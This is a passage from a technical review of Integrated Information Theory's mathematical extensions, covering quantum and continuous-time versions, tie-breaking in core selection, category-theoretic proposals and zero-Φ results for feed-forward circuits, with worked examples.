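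*Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* notes that the 2018 theory has the abstract structure Kleiner and Tull described but does not converge to classical IIT. Their definition takes the data for qubits and the data for bits as separate inputs, and it does not require the two to agree where a qubit behaves like a bit. A theorist could add the condition that quantum repertoires equal classical ones whenever the states and dynamics involve no superposition, but the 2018 theory would fail it.

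The 2023 version would pass, but it doesn't fit Kleiner and Tull's definition, since it uses the rules of IIT 4.0 for selecting states and comparing partitions. One could combine its repertoires with the older IIT 3.0 algorithm, but the result still couldn't match the classical Φ. IIT 3.0 uses directed cuts, and a general directed cut requires copying an unknown quantum state, which is impossible.

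### Two ways for three qubits to be entangled

The 2023 method can also describe the internal structure of a single state, if T does nothing. Unentangled qubits then constrain only themselves. Three entangled qubits can do more, and physicists distinguish two basic kinds of three-way entanglement:

GHZ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2,  W = (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3.

In the GHZ state, only the three qubits together specify anything, whereas in the W state every qubit, every pair and the whole trio do. This matches a known physical difference, since discarding one qubit leaves the other two entangled in the W state but not in the GHZ state.

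The result for the GHZ state, however, depends on the grouping rule. Any two of its qubits always agree when measured in the 0/1 basis. The 2018 version gives each pair a φ of 1/2 for this agreement, while the 2023 version treats it as an ordinary correlation and removes it. The justification for removing it is weaker here than for the CNOT, because the correlation is already in the pair's own present state and no noise from outside the mechanism produced it.

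### The missing past of a measured qubit

Both quantum versions use T† for causes, which works well for *unitary* evolution, the reversible kind that an isolated quantum system undergoes. Measurement is not reversible, which creates a problem for causes but not for effects, because a qubit about to be measured has a known mixture of possible results as its future.

Suppose a measurement has just found a qubit in state |0⟩. Classical IIT would assume that all past states were equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule. For a qubit, the answer depends on which past states are considered. If they are |0⟩ and |1⟩, the past state must have been |0⟩. If they are |+⟩ and |−⟩, each would have given this result half the time, so both remain equally likely. An equal mixture of either pair has the same density matrix, the maximally mixed state, so this quantum version of noise does not determine a cause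 repertoire.

Applying T† anyway and rescaling the result would give |0⟩, but this amounts to making the first assumption without an argument for it. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham say they know of no way to assign probabilities to the possible pasts, and that earlier proposals have the same problem.

They add that the answer depends on what a measurement is. If the quantum state collapses at random, the state afterwards contains almost no information about its causes. Quantum systems would then be poor candidates for consciousness, and larger-scale descriptions could be selected instead. A deterministic theory with hidden variables might give the same state much more cause information. The many-worlds interpretation avoids the problem because it has no collapse, but an analysis of the universal quantum state would pick out systems that extend across all its branches, never a person within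 one branch. A theory that was supposed to follow from experience alone would therefore depend on an unsettled question in physics.

Mixed states raise a related problem, because a qubit entangled with its surroundings has no pure state of its own. IIT requires a conscious system to be in a specific state, and Albantakis, Prentner and Durham leave open whether a mixed state qualifies. They tested a CNOT on an equal mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩. The pair had an effect on the second output alone, with a φ of 1 ibit. Adding a third qubit, entangled with the other two, preserved this effect and added others that span all three. The two-qubit analysis is therefore correct but misses part of the structure.

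They expect that the rest of IIT 4.0, including φₛ and Φ, could be extended in the same way, but they have not done this. They also point to unresolved questions about irreversible gates and qubits in loops.

### Work since 2023

No newer quantum version seems to have replaced these two. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023; revised March 2026) still cites only the 2018 and 2023 proposals and Kleiner and Tull's reconstruction as quantum extensions of IIT. It uses the swapping pair to study theories in which consciousness makes quantum states collapse.

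McQueen and colleagues give a physical example in which two photons travel in optical cables that cross without touching and feed back into each other. Each photon's polarisation serves as a qubit. If the units are the photons, each keeps its own state, so the pair is not integrated. If the units are the two places where the photons arrive, the places exchange states at every step, so the pair has a positive Φ. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, citing IIT's principle that what exists is whatever exists the most.

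That principle was meant to choose between overlapping groups of given units, and using it to choose the units themselves extends it considerably. Under this extension, two photons that never interact count as a conscious system. Zanardi and colleagues suggested instead minimising Φ over every mathematically possible division of the system into two parts, whether or not the parts correspond to physical objects. This would make integration much harder to achieve and to calculate.

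McQueen and colleagues then put the pair into a superposition of the states (0, 0) and (1, 0). In the IIT 3.0 version they use, these states have the same Φ but different Q-shapes, so they call the result a superposition of conscious states and leave its interpretation to a future, more general IIT. The 2018 theory already assigns the superposed pair a single Q-shape, with |+⟩ in place of |0⟩ or |1⟩, and the usual Φ of 1/2.

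Collapse theories must also specify how fast each superposition collapses, and McQueen and colleagues want this rate to depend on how different the superposed experiences are. They show that a single collapse operator cannot do this even for two units, because it places the four states on a line, while the distances between their Q-shapes are those of a square. Giving every component of a Q-shape its own operator takes 27 operators for two classical bits and 99 for two qubits.

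They calculate that in IIT 4.0 all four states of the pair have the same structure and so the same experience. A superposition of them would then involve no difference in consciousness.

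## Extending the definition to continuous states and continuous time

Both quantum versions of IIT still evolve in discrete steps and apply only to finite-dimensional systems, so they do not cover voltages, moving bodies or fields. Barrett and Mediano raised this objection for systems with unbounded states and for systems with memory. To address it, *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* defines new repertoires that replace the one-step transition operator with whole trajectories and the uniform distribution with a measure of volume.

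### Trajectories instead of steps

A *trajectory* gives the state of a system, or the probabilities of its states, at every time t, where t = 0 is the present. Kleiner and Tull assume that the laws of physics assign a trajectory to every state. To find what a mechanism M implies for a purview P at time t, they set M to its present state s_M, start the remaining units Mᶜ in each of their possible states v, follow every trajectory to time t and take the average:

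p(P, M, t) = the average, over all states v of Mᶜ, of P's distribution at time t when the system starts in (s_M, v).

One step ahead, this equals the effect repertoire that IIT 3.0 assigns to a single unit. Continuous time has no next step, so the theorist must choose t. Kleiner and Tull mention a fixed interval Δ and the rate of change at t = 0, but they prefer the limits in the distant future and the distant past:

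eff′ₛ(M, P) = the product, over all units Pᵢ in P, of lim p(Pᵢ, M, t) as t → +∞,

caus′ₛ(M, P) = λ × the product, over all units Mᵢ in M, of lim p(P, Mᵢ, t) as t → −∞.

As before, λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Kleiner and Tull say they do not find these definitions satisfying as a general IIT. They offer them to show that changing only the repertoires can get around the restrictions of IIT 3.0.

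### Waiting forever

The limits may not exist, as the two bits that copy each other show. Suppose A is 1 and B is random. After one step, B is 1 and A is random. After two steps, A is 1 again and B is random. The probability that B is 1 alternates between 1 and 1/2, even if the actual state, with both bits at 1, never changes. This probability has no limit, so A has no effect repertoire over B and Φ is undefined.

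In discrete time, using neighbouring steps avoids the problem, and Kleiner and Tull call this the obvious choice. But a frictionless spring behaves the same way in continuous time. Its present position determines its velocity a quarter of a period later and its position half a period later, and this alternation continues indefinitely.

Adding a little noise makes the limit exist, but Φ is zero there. If each bit copies the other correctly 99% of the time, then A being 1 gives B a probability of 0.99 of being 1 after one step, 0.57 after 99 steps and 1/2 in the limit. This network is *ergodic* and *aperiodic*: it can get from any state to any other, and it has no fixed cycle. Its long-run probabilities therefore do not depend on where it started, so every mechanism has the same effect repertoire as the empty mechanism. This makes every φ zero, and so Φ is zero too, whatever the causes are.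 Computed one step ahead, the same network has a Φ of 0.48, compared with 0.5 without noise.

The same thing happens in continuous time. A finite, memoryless random system in continuous time cannot get stuck in a cycle, so its limits always exist. But if it can get from every state to every other, the limits are the same for all starting states, and Φ is zero.

The limits are informative only for systems that can settle into different states. Suppose each bit copies the other at random moments, without error. The bits eventually agree and then stop changing. If A starts at 1 and B is random, both end at 1 with probability 3/4, so A's long-run effect on B has a φ of 1/4. Even extremely rare copying errors would reduce this to zero. The formula for causes doesn't work here either, because the rule does not determine the past. Two bits that agree now may have disagreed earlier, and calculating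 how likely that is requires a further assumption.

The limits are also an odd guide to a brain, since every brain eventually dies, whatever its present state.

A fixed interval Δ avoids these problems, but someone has to choose it. For the spring, the initial position affects only the velocity after a quarter of a period, and only the position after half a period. The rate of change at t = 0 requires no such choice, but its entries add up to zero, so it is not a probability distribution. It is also unclear what multiplying the rates of several units would mean.

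### Cuts without a transition operator

The parts of IIT 3.0 that Kleiner and Tull do not change also depend on the one-step operator T. Without it, subsystems and cuts need new definitions, which Kleiner and Tull do not give. Their trajectories are enough to define the φ of a mechanism within the whole system, but not Φ.

A definition of a cut in continuous time would have to specify how fast the noise changes. Suppose a voltage x follows an input y according to dx/dt = y − x, where y lies between −1 and 1, and a cut replaces y with noise. If the noise is a single random value that stays fixed, x approaches that value. If the noise keeps changing, its values average out, and the faster it changes, the closer x stays to 0. This question does not arise in IIT 3.0, where the noise changes once per time step.

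### Volume instead of uniform probability

Continuous states are easier to handle when their range is closed and bounded, an exception that Barrett and Mediano already allowed. Suppose two dials, A and B, swap angles at each step. A circle has a natural uniform distribution, its *Haar measure*, which stays the same when the circle rotates. If the circumference is 1, the earth mover's distance between a definite angle and the uniform distribution is 1/4, the average distance from one point on the circle to the others. Each dial has a φ of 1/4, and Φ is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8. The algorithm did not have to change to handle continuous states, which supports Kleiner and Tull's main point.

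For an unbounded range, Kleiner and Tull use *Lebesgue measure*, which is ordinary length, area or volume. An average over an infinite volume might itself be infinite, so they restrict it to a "sufficiently large neighbourhood" N of the present state of Mᶜ, with a finite volume μ(N):

p(P, M, t) = κ ∫_N (P's distribution at time t, starting from (s_M, v)) dμ(v).

They warn that the result might not be normalisable and add a special distance for that case. But each trajectory has a total probability of 1, so the integral totals μ(N), and setting κ to 1/μ(N) always gives an ordinary probability distribution. The formula therefore amounts to a uniform distribution over N.

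The value of φ depends on the range over which variables are randomised. Suppose a unit Z switches on at the next step if x + y is positive, where x is now 1 and y is now 0. To find the effect of x on Z, one randomises y uniformly between −L and L. If L is greater than 1, Z switches on with probability 1/2 + 1/(2L). Randomising x as well, over the same range, lowers this probability to 1/2. The effect therefore has a φ of 1/(2L), which is 0.25 for L = 2 and 0.005 for L = 100.

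Even when N is very large, φ depends on the shape of N. If both variables range from −L to 2L instead, φ approaches 1/9 as L grows, not zero. Kleiner and Tull do not specify what size or shape N should have.

Lebesgue measure also depends on which variable describes the state. Suppose a resistance lies between 1 and 3 ohms. If all resistances are equally likely, it is below 2 ohms with probability 1/2. One could equally well describe the component by its conductance, 1 divided by the resistance. If all conductances are equally likely, the resistance is below 2 ohms with probability 3/4. This dependence affects bounded ranges too, unless the physics singles out a variable, as the symmetry of the circle does for the dials.

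### Why fields remain out of reach

The preprint of *The Mathematical Structure* gave quantum theory as an example where the maximally mixed state already serves in place of the uniform distribution. The formula for this state divides by the dimension, so the state exists only if the dimension is finite. But in finite dimension the density matrices form a closed and bounded set, which was not the difficult case. The journal version omits the example.

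Quantum fields have infinite dimension. Even a single vibrating mode of the electromagnetic field has infinitely many energy levels, and no probability distribution can make them all equally likely.

Classical fields are no easier. A field has a value at every point in space, so its possible states form an infinite-dimensional space. Such spaces have no counterpart of Lebesgue measure, although Kleiner and Tull state that a canonical uniform measure exists for all relevant classical systems with unbounded states. A ball in an infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many non-overlapping smaller balls of equal size. If the smaller balls had any volume, the large one would have infinite volume, so no ball can have a volume that is both finite and greater than zero. The neighbourhood N that the formula needs therefore does not exist.

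A field also has infinitely many regions, which violates the assumption of finitely many subsystems. Kleiner and Tull suggest a way to relax this assumption but do not work it out.

### Systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano illustrated the problem of memory with a random walk, in which a walker moves one place left or right at each step with equal probability. The walker's position is memoryless, but a record of only whether the walker is to the right of a certain line is not. Predicting this bit requires the probability that the walker is immediately beside the line, which the bit's present value does not determine. Barrett and Mediano considered randomising an ever longer stretch of the past, but concluded that the predictions would not converge for systems like this one.

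Kleiner and Tull say that their definitions apply whether or not a system has memory, because the definitions require only a trajectory for each state. Barrett and colleagues replied in April 2026 that if a system has memory, its present state does not determine a trajectory. The algorithm has to calculate how one part evolves when the present state of another part is unknown. If the dynamics have memory, assigning probabilities to the unknown state does not determine how the first part evolves.

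In the pub example, suppose Ann goes exactly when Ben was there on both previous evenings. Replacing Ben's attendance tonight with a coin toss does not determine Ann's probability of going tomorrow, because that also depends on whether Ben went last night. The probability is 1/4 if a separate coin toss decided his attendance last night, and 1/2 if he did the same last night as tonight.

One could include last night's attendance in the present state, and Kleiner and Tull do assume that physicists define states so that each has a trajectory. But this describes the system differently, with different subsystems and cuts, and IIT requires a value at every grain, including those with memory. For the random walk, the fuller state is the walker's position, which has an unbounded range. If the walker is equally likely to be at any of the first L places to the right of the line, the probability of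 still being on the right after one step is 1 − 1/(2L). This probability again depends on the size of the neighbourhood, but here it approaches 1 as L grows.

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), from Tononi's group, consider coarse units whose state depends on several successive updates of finer ones. They give equal weight to every sequence of fine-grained states that fits the coarse units' present state. This always produces definite probabilities, so memory at a coarse grain no longer leaves the formulas undefined. However, some of these sequences could never occur in the system, and the method assumes a finite set of binary units that are memoryless at the finest grain.

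The problem also arises in simulations. In *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026) calculated Φ for three model neurons. They simulated each neuron's voltage precisely but recorded only whether the neuron fired. When voltages did not carry over from one step to the next, the neurons acted as logic gates, and Φ matched the known values for those gates. When voltages decayed more slowly, average Φ tended to rise. But two silent neurons could then have different voltages, and so different futures. Danilczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the Markov condition. They filled their transition table with frequencies from simulated runs, so the distribution of hidden voltages depended on those runs.

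Other researchers have built continuous or path-based versions of IIT without Kleiner and Tull's limits. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) derives the repertoires of IIT 3.0 from maximally random probability distributions over whole paths, subject to constraints. Because the paths cover a finite period, the derivation avoids infinite limits, but the modeler must choose the period's length.

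*Informational structures* (Esteban, Galadí and colleagues, 2018) starts from a system's *global attractor*, the set of states that its trajectories approach in the long run. This set can include the routes between resting states as well as the resting states, so it retains information that Kleiner and Tull's limits discard. The paper still turns the resting states into a transition table, but a follow-up, *Informational Structures and Informational Fields as a Prototype*, drops the table and describes IIT's postulates using a *Lyapunov functional*, a quantity that decreases along a system's trajectories until the system comes to rest.

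## Checking that the answer is unique, and repairs proposed from category theory

A generalised IIT is supposed to assign one experience to each system in each state. Kleiner and Tull's algorithm can fail to do this, even for a system of two bits, because it selects the purview and the subsystem with the highest integration level, and several candidates can tie. Tull and Kleiner concede that the algorithm is therefore "not even well-defined" and hope that category theory can repair it.

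The algorithm also looks for minima, but ties there don't affect the result. If two ways of dividing a purview tie for the smallest effect, the algorithm uses only the size of that effect, which is the same for both. When it looks for a maximum, however, it uses the selected purview and its repertoire, and tied purviews have different repertoires.

### One bit copied twice

Suppose that bit A keeps its own state at every step and bit B copies A. Both are now in state 1, so A's present state guarantees that both will be 1 at the next step. A has three candidate effects:

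- Over A alone, replacing A's influence with a coin toss lowers the probability of a 1 from 1 to 1/2, so φ is 1/2.
- Over B alone, the same calculation gives 1/2.
- Over A and B together, the weakest split removes A's influence on only one of the two bits, so φ is again 1/2.

A therefore has no unique core effect. Its core cause is A itself, also at level 1/2. B affects nothing, and the two bits together are reducible, so the only concept is that of A.

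A symmetric cut between the bits makes B random and leaves A unchanged, so A's core effect after the cut is A alone. The algorithm compares this effect with the original one and weights the distance by A's φ of 1/2. The result depends on which of the tied purviews was used as the original core effect.

| Original core effect of A | Φ with IIT 3.0's distance | Φ with total variation |
|---|---|---|
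| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These figures come from applying the definitions by hand. In the second row, B's state was certain and A's was random before the cut, and afterwards A's is certain and B's is random. IIT 3.0's distance adds the two shifts of 1/2, whereas total variation does not. With either distance, the definition does not settle whether the pair is conscious.

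With the directed cuts of IIT 3.0, the pair's Φ is zero because B has no influence on A, so a cut from B to A changes nothing. But Φ is zero only if the theorist selects the same purview before and after the cut. Selecting B before and A after gives a distance of 1/2, even though the cut and uncut systems are identical.

Engineers call this arrangement *fan-out*. It is common in digital circuits, where the output of one gate usually feeds several others. If n bits copy the same bit, every non-empty group of them is a tied purview, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, or 1,023 for ten copies.

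Even if exact ties never occur in real hardware because no two wires are equally reliable, tiny differences in reliability can determine whether Φ is zero. Suppose A copies itself correctly 99% of the time and B copies A correctly 99.1% of the time. B is then the unique core effect, and under the symmetric cut Φ is about 0.48. Swapping the two error rates makes A the core effect and Φ zero.

### Ties in published results

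Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, measured how much ties affect IIT 3.0 in practice. They modified PyPhi to follow every option at each tie instead of picking one. For a network of one AND gate and one OR gate, each receiving input from both, this produced 83 different values of Φ, including zero.

They then analysed ten small systems, most from published work. Only one, the pair of bits that copy each other, had a single Φ value, which PyPhi gives as 1. The network of OR, AND and XOR gates from the original presentation of IIT 3.0 had several values, including 1.92. A three-unit model of the cell cycle in fission yeast had 244 values between 0 and 0.83. The published value was 0.09, and the paper that reported it had taken the positive result as a sign that the three units form an integrated and biologically important group.

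Hanson and Walker may overstate the case when they call all these values equally valid. Because the program follows every branch, some values may come from selecting one purview in the intact system and another in the cut system, as in the comparison of two identical systems above. A consistent rule for selecting purviews would exclude those values, but the definition of IIT 3.0 does not include one.

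### Rules for breaking ties

In a footnote to their definition of a core, Kleiner and Tull set the core to the empty system if the maximum does not exist. Read literally, this rule never applies to ties, because they assume a finite number of subsystems, and a finite list of numbers always has a maximum, even if several candidates reach it. Their paper, *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, lists non-unique cores as an unsolved problem, so the footnote was probably not meant to solve it.

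Extending the footnote to ties would give a definite answer but a poor one. In the example, A would lose its core effect because it affects two things equally, and the only concept would be lost with it. The results would be worse for whole systems. Two identical, unconnected pairs of copying bits both have a Φ of 1/2, so they would tie for major complex and the empty system would be selected. Each pair's existence would then prevent the other from being conscious.

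Researchers had already proposed several other rules. Oizumi and colleagues select the largest of the tied purviews because it specifies more of the system for the same φ. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) selects the smallest, citing IIT's principle that one should not multiply causes beyond necessity. It also offers a modified Φ that avoids the choice, but Hanson and Walker object that this discards the probability distributions IIT uses to describe the quality of experience. Moon rejects all tied purviews because removing any one of them would leave φ unchanged. Hanson and Walker point out that this gives the AND and OR network a Φ of zero, although both gates combine information from two sources.

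In the example of the copied bit, the smallest-purview rule cannot choose between A and B because they are the same size. The largest-purview rule selects both bits and gives 1/4. Hanson and Walker object that tied purviews are often the same size, so the largest need not be unique either. In that case PyPhi, which uses the largest-purview rule, takes the first of the largest purviews on its list.

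This objection fails for effects in IIT 3.0, because the product rule and the summed distance make the damage to a purview equal to the sum of the damage to its units. Suppose two purviews, P and Q, share the highest φ. Any real split of their union also splits P or Q, so it does at least as much damage as the least damaging split of that purview. The union therefore has the highest φ too, and combining all the tied purviews gives a single largest one.

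The argument does not extend to the causes of mechanisms with several units. Suppose that unit C computes "A or B", unit D computes "A or not B", and both are now 1. Over A and B together, the product rule correctly gives a probability of 1 that A was 1. Over A alone, it gives a probability of only 4/5. The argument requires the repertoire of a combined purview to determine the repertoires of its parts, and this no longer holds.

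IIT 4.0 removes the tie in the example by changing the permitted partitions. A partition that keeps a mechanism whole must now cut it off from the entire purview. For A's effect on both bits, this cut lowers the probability of the state 11 from 1 to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The loss for either bit alone is 1 ibit, so both bits together are the unique core effect.

Other ties remain, and the new requirement to select specific states creates more. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* gives two examples from the CNOT gate, whose second output is 1 only when the inputs differ. For the input 10, the two inputs together have an effect of 1 ibit both on the second output alone and on the two outputs together. If the second output is 1, the past states 10 and 01 are equally good causes.

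Albantakis and colleagues resolve such ties in several ways:

- If overlapping systems tie for the highest φₛ, none of them is a complex, and the theory moves on to the next best system that is unique.
- If several cause or effect states tie for a whole system, the theory selects the one with the highest φₛ, and then the one that gives the highest Φ.
- If a mechanism's causes or effects tie across purviews, the theory selects those that maximise the system's Φ. Within one purview, it selects the state that agrees with the state selected by the whole system.

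Once the complex is settled, maximising Φ fixes the quantity of consciousness, because all the choices that reach the maximum have the same Φ, but it does not automatically fix the quality. Albantakis and colleagues say that any remaining ties will in general be between structures that are identical from the system's own perspective, but they do not prove this. The rule also makes a mechanism's effect depend on which option would make the whole system more conscious, which fits poorly with the idea that the mechanism itself specifies its effect. It also takes a lot of computation, since ten mechanisms with three tied options each have 59,049 combinations. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* uses a shortcut, selecting the larger purview and reporting any ties that remain.

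The rule for overlapping systems has a different drawback, in that an arbitrarily small change in the wiring can determine which units are conscious. Suppose B is linked equally strongly to A and to C, and the pairs AB and BC tie for the highest φₛ. Then neither pair is a complex. If one link becomes even slightly stronger, its pair becomes a complex.

### What a universal property could fix

In a footnote, Kleiner and Tull suggest a more radical repair. Category theory has long used universal properties and limits to study when something exists uniquely, and they propose that one might rebuild the algorithm on these ideas without requiring a distance.

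A *universal property* identifies an object by its maps to and from other objects. For example, the product of two objects X and Y is an object P with a map to X and a map to Y, such that any other object with maps to both has exactly one compatible map to P. If Q has the same property, there is exactly one compatible map from P to Q and exactly one from Q to P. Going from P to Q and back is a compatible map from P to itself. The identity map on P is also compatible, and only one such map can exist, so the two are equal. The same holds for Q, so P and Q are isomorphic in exactly one compatible way. A *limit* generalises the product from two objects to any diagram of objects and maps.

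The core has a simple description of this kind. The objects are the candidate purviews, and there is one arrow from P to Q whenever Q's φ is at least as high as P's. A core is then a *terminal object*, one that receives exactly one arrow from every object. In the example, A, B and the two together are all terminal, so they are isomorphic in this category. This makes the answer unique in the categorical sense, but the three purviews still lead to different values of Φ, a difference the category doesn't capture.

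Another choice of arrows works better. Among the tied effects, an arrow goes from P to Q exactly when Q contains P. The combination of all the tied purviews is then the only terminal object, which recovers the largest-purview rule for effects. But tied causes may have no terminal object, and maps alone do not explain why containment is the right relation.

Kleiner and Tull do not say which category or diagram would define the core. Dropping the distance would also remove φ and Φ, which are distances, so a purely categorical version would need another way to express the amount of consciousness.

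The appendix of Tull and Kleiner's companion paper takes some first steps. It proves that an object's decompositions can be ordered by containment, with the whole object at the top and the empty part at the bottom, and that exchanging the two parts reverses this order. It also defines an integration level for families of processes in any process theory, but this level is again the smallest distance to a decomposed version, and the appendix does not replace the core.

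### Turning the theory into a functor

Tull and Kleiner also suggest that the class of systems should form a category and that an IIT should be a *functor* from it to a category of experiences. A functor sends objects to objects and maps to maps, preserving identity maps and composition. Kleiner and Tull's present theory assigns an experience space to each system but does not define any maps between systems, so it supplies only the part of a functor that acts on objects.

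Relabelling the units is the safest kind of map to start with. The map must preserve the division into units as well as the dynamics. If it had to preserve only the dynamics, Albantakis and colleagues' three tollbooth circuits would be isomorphic, although IIT assigns them different experiences.

Even relabelling restricts how ties can be broken. Suppose bit A is copied to bits B and C, which are otherwise alike and in the same state. Swapping B and C leaves the system unchanged, so a functor must assign it an experience that the swap also leaves unchanged. If A's core effect were B alone, the swap would turn it into C. The core effect must therefore include both B and C or neither, so a rule that breaks ties by taking the first item on a list cannot be functorial.

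A richer category would also include a map from each subsystem into the larger system. Here the present algorithm fails in both directions, if a functor must match the actual experiences and respect rescaling:

- *From part to whole.* In the pair of bits that copy each other, A alone has an experience of intensity zero and the pair has one of intensity 1/2. A map that respects rescaling sends zero times an experience to zero times its image, so it cannot turn the first into the second.
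- *From whole to part.* Place the two copying bits beside a more integrated network, with no connection between them. The network is the major complex, so the experience of the whole stays the same when both bits change from 1 to 0. The experience that the algorithm assigns to the pair alone does change. No function can send the same experience of the whole to two different experiences of the part.

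The first failure comes from integration, since a whole can have an experience that its parts lack. The second comes from exclusion, since the result contains no information about losing candidates. Integration and exclusion are both central claims of IIT, so a more careful formalization will not remove the conflict. A functorial version would need fewer maps between systems or weaker maps between experiences.

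The maps between experiences also need a definition. One candidate is the *variations* that Kleiner and Ludwig use in their test for mathematical structure. These are partial mappings from the aspects of one experience to the aspects of another, so some aspects may disappear and new ones may appear. Variations compose, so they could serve as the arrows of a category. Another natural choice is maps that never increase distances, but then Kleiner and Tull's "product" of experience spaces is not a categorical product. A categorical product requires the map that sends e to the pair (e, e), and this map doubles every distance because their definition adds the distances of the components.

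No one seems to have built a functorial version of the full algorithm. Newer reconstructions still use maxima. Kearney, for example, defines the core cause as the subsystem with the highest integrated cause information.

### Other uses of category theory around IIT

A working functor existed before Kleiner and Tull's project, for a simpler theory without cores. *On the information-theoretic structure of distributed measurements* (Balduzzi, 2011) treats any physical system as a measuring device. A network's output carries information about which inputs could have caused it. Balduzzi examines how the measurement made by a whole network relates to those made by its parts.

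The objects of Balduzzi's first category are subsystems, defined as sets of connections, and its arrows are inclusions. A functor assigns to each subsystem the measuring devices possible on it, and to each inclusion a way of restricting a device on the larger subsystem to the smaller one. Because restriction goes from larger to smaller, mathematicians call the functor a *presheaf*. The network's actual rules determine one device for each subsystem, and the collection of these devices is the *quale*.

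Balduzzi proves that devices that agree where they overlap can always be glued into a device on the combined subsystem, but that the result need not be unique. For example, knowing that two coins are each fair does not settle whether they land independently or always match. This non-uniqueness differs from a tie because the network's rules do determine the whole, even though the parts alone do not.

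Balduzzi considers it an advantage because it allows a whole to do more than its parts. A second theorem shows that if a measurement breaks down into independent measurements by the parts, its information is the sum of theirs. A whole can therefore generate more information than the sum only if its measurement does not break down in this way. For example, when an XOR gate outputs 0, its inputs were 00 or 11, which gives one bit of information about the pair and none about either input alone. Balduzzi calls the excess *entanglement*, but it has no direct relation to quantum entanglement. These theorems are about information in finite networks, and they do not determine which subsystem is conscious or show that a quale is an experience.

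In 2016, Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo proposed using category theory to examine IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a structure calculated from a physical system. Experiences would form one category and the calculated structures another, and researchers would look for a functor that translates relations in one into relations in the other. The proposal is a research programme and doesn't prove that such a functor exists. It assumes that IIT assigns a definite structure to each state, which ties can prevent.

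Phillips and Tsuchiya later proposed that universal properties could account for the essential properties of experience listed in IIT's axioms. This proposal concerns the theory's starting point and does not provide a rule for the algorithm to choose among tied purviews.

The most ambitious plan is *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, a 2020 funding proposal by Kleiner, Tull and colleagues, including Bob Coecke, a pioneer of process theories. It proposes to express several theories of consciousness as functors from physical systems to experiences. These include predictive processing, which describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input, and global neuronal workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when a central network makes it available to the rest of the brain. The group hoped to compare these theories with IIT in a common language and eventually unify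 them.

For IIT, the proposal repeats the mapping from the 2020 papers and adds no maps between systems. For predictive processing, the plan is to express the minimisation of prediction error through limits and colimits. This would have the same problem as the core, because a limit in an ordered set of numbers gives the lowest value but does not identify which of several models with that value determines the experience.

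## Testing why feed-forward circuits score zero

IIT's best-known result is that a feed-forward system has a Φ of zero. Ties between candidates do not affect this result, because every candidate in such a system scores zero. But the result does depend on how the theory cuts a system in two. For example, a chain of three bits scores zero under two published kinds of cut and 1/4 under another.

### A general condition for zero

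If some non-trivial cut z of a system S leaves every repertoire and its decomposed versions unchanged, and the distance from any element to itself is zero, then the integration level of S is zero in any generalised IIT.

The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. Each φ is the smallest distance between a repertoire and its decomposed versions, so S and Sᶻ have the same φ for every mechanism and purview. They therefore have the same cores, provided the theorist breaks ties the same way for both, and so the same concepts and the same Q-shape, Q. The distance between Q-shapes is a sum over their components, so d(Q, Q) = 0. No distance is negative, so the minimum over all cuts is also zero.

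This argument does not refer to bits, probabilities or time, but it does need the condition d(e, e) = 0, which *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* never imposes. If every distance were set to 1, even from an element to itself, every system with a non-trivial cut would have a positive level. The earth mover's distance, the trace distance and the intrinsic difference all meet the condition.

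In a feed-forward system, the first unit in the order receives no input from the others or from itself. A directed cut that replaces the later units' influence on it with noise therefore changes nothing, and the system's level is zero. Every subsystem of two or more units is also feed-forward, because holding the outside units in their present states cannot create a new influence. A single unit that does not influence itself has no concept. Every candidate therefore scores zero, so Φ is zero.

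The ban on self-influence matters in IIT 4.0. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* treats a single unit as a whole with no parts to separate, so all the information it specifies about itself counts as integrated. Under the IIT 4.0 formula, a bit that reliably keeps its own state has a φₛ of 1 ibit. If such a bit supplied the input to a feed-forward circuit, the whole circuit would still score zero, but the input bit would be a complex on its own.

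Many systems that are not feed-forward also score zero under directed cuts. If one group of units influences the rest and receives nothing back, a cut from the rest to that group removes no connections, so the whole system scores zero even if both groups contain loops. Either group may still contain a complex.

A system can also score zero because it has no concepts. Suppose bit A is random at each step and bit B copies it. A has an effect but no cause, and B has a cause but no effect, so neither has a concept. The two bits together are reducible, so they have no concept either. The pair therefore scores zero under every kind of cut, because there are no concepts for a cut to disturb.

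### Three cuts of a three-bit chain

Adding a third bit, C, which copies B, gives the chain A → B → C. A fresh coin toss still sets A at every step, and all three bits are now in state 1. The values below come from applying the definitions by hand.

Only B has a concept. B's present state implies that A was 1 and that C will be 1. Replacing either connection with noise lowers the probability of the corresponding state from 1 to 1/2, so B has a φ of 1/2. A has no cause and C has no effect. Every larger mechanism is reducible because its causes and effects are just those of its members taken separately.

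IIT 3.0 allows a directed cut that replaces the influence of B and C on A with noise. A does not depend on either of them, so the cut leaves the chain's dynamics unchanged. The level is therefore zero by the general result above.

*Symmetric cut.* In IIT(**Class**), the toy classical theory of Tull and Kleiner, a cut removes influence in both directions. Separating A from the other two bits makes B random. B loses its cause but keeps its effect, so the Q-shape moves by

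φ(B) × (change in cause + change in effect) = 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4.

Separating C from the other two removes B's effect instead and again gives 1/4. Isolating B removes both and gives 1/2. The smallest value is 1/4. No smaller group of bits has a concept, so the whole chain is the major complex and Φ is 1/4.

In its section on quantum systems, *The Mathematical Structure* makes a cut by replacing one part with noise and then running the whole system for one step. The same formula can also be applied to bits. Replacing C changes nothing, because no bit depends on C, so the level is zero.

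| Kind of cut | Weakest cut of the chain | Change to B's concept | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | B and C no longer influence A | None | 0 |
| Symmetric | A, or C, separated from the rest | Loses its cause, or its effect | 1/4 |
| Quantum section | C replaced by noise | None | 0 |

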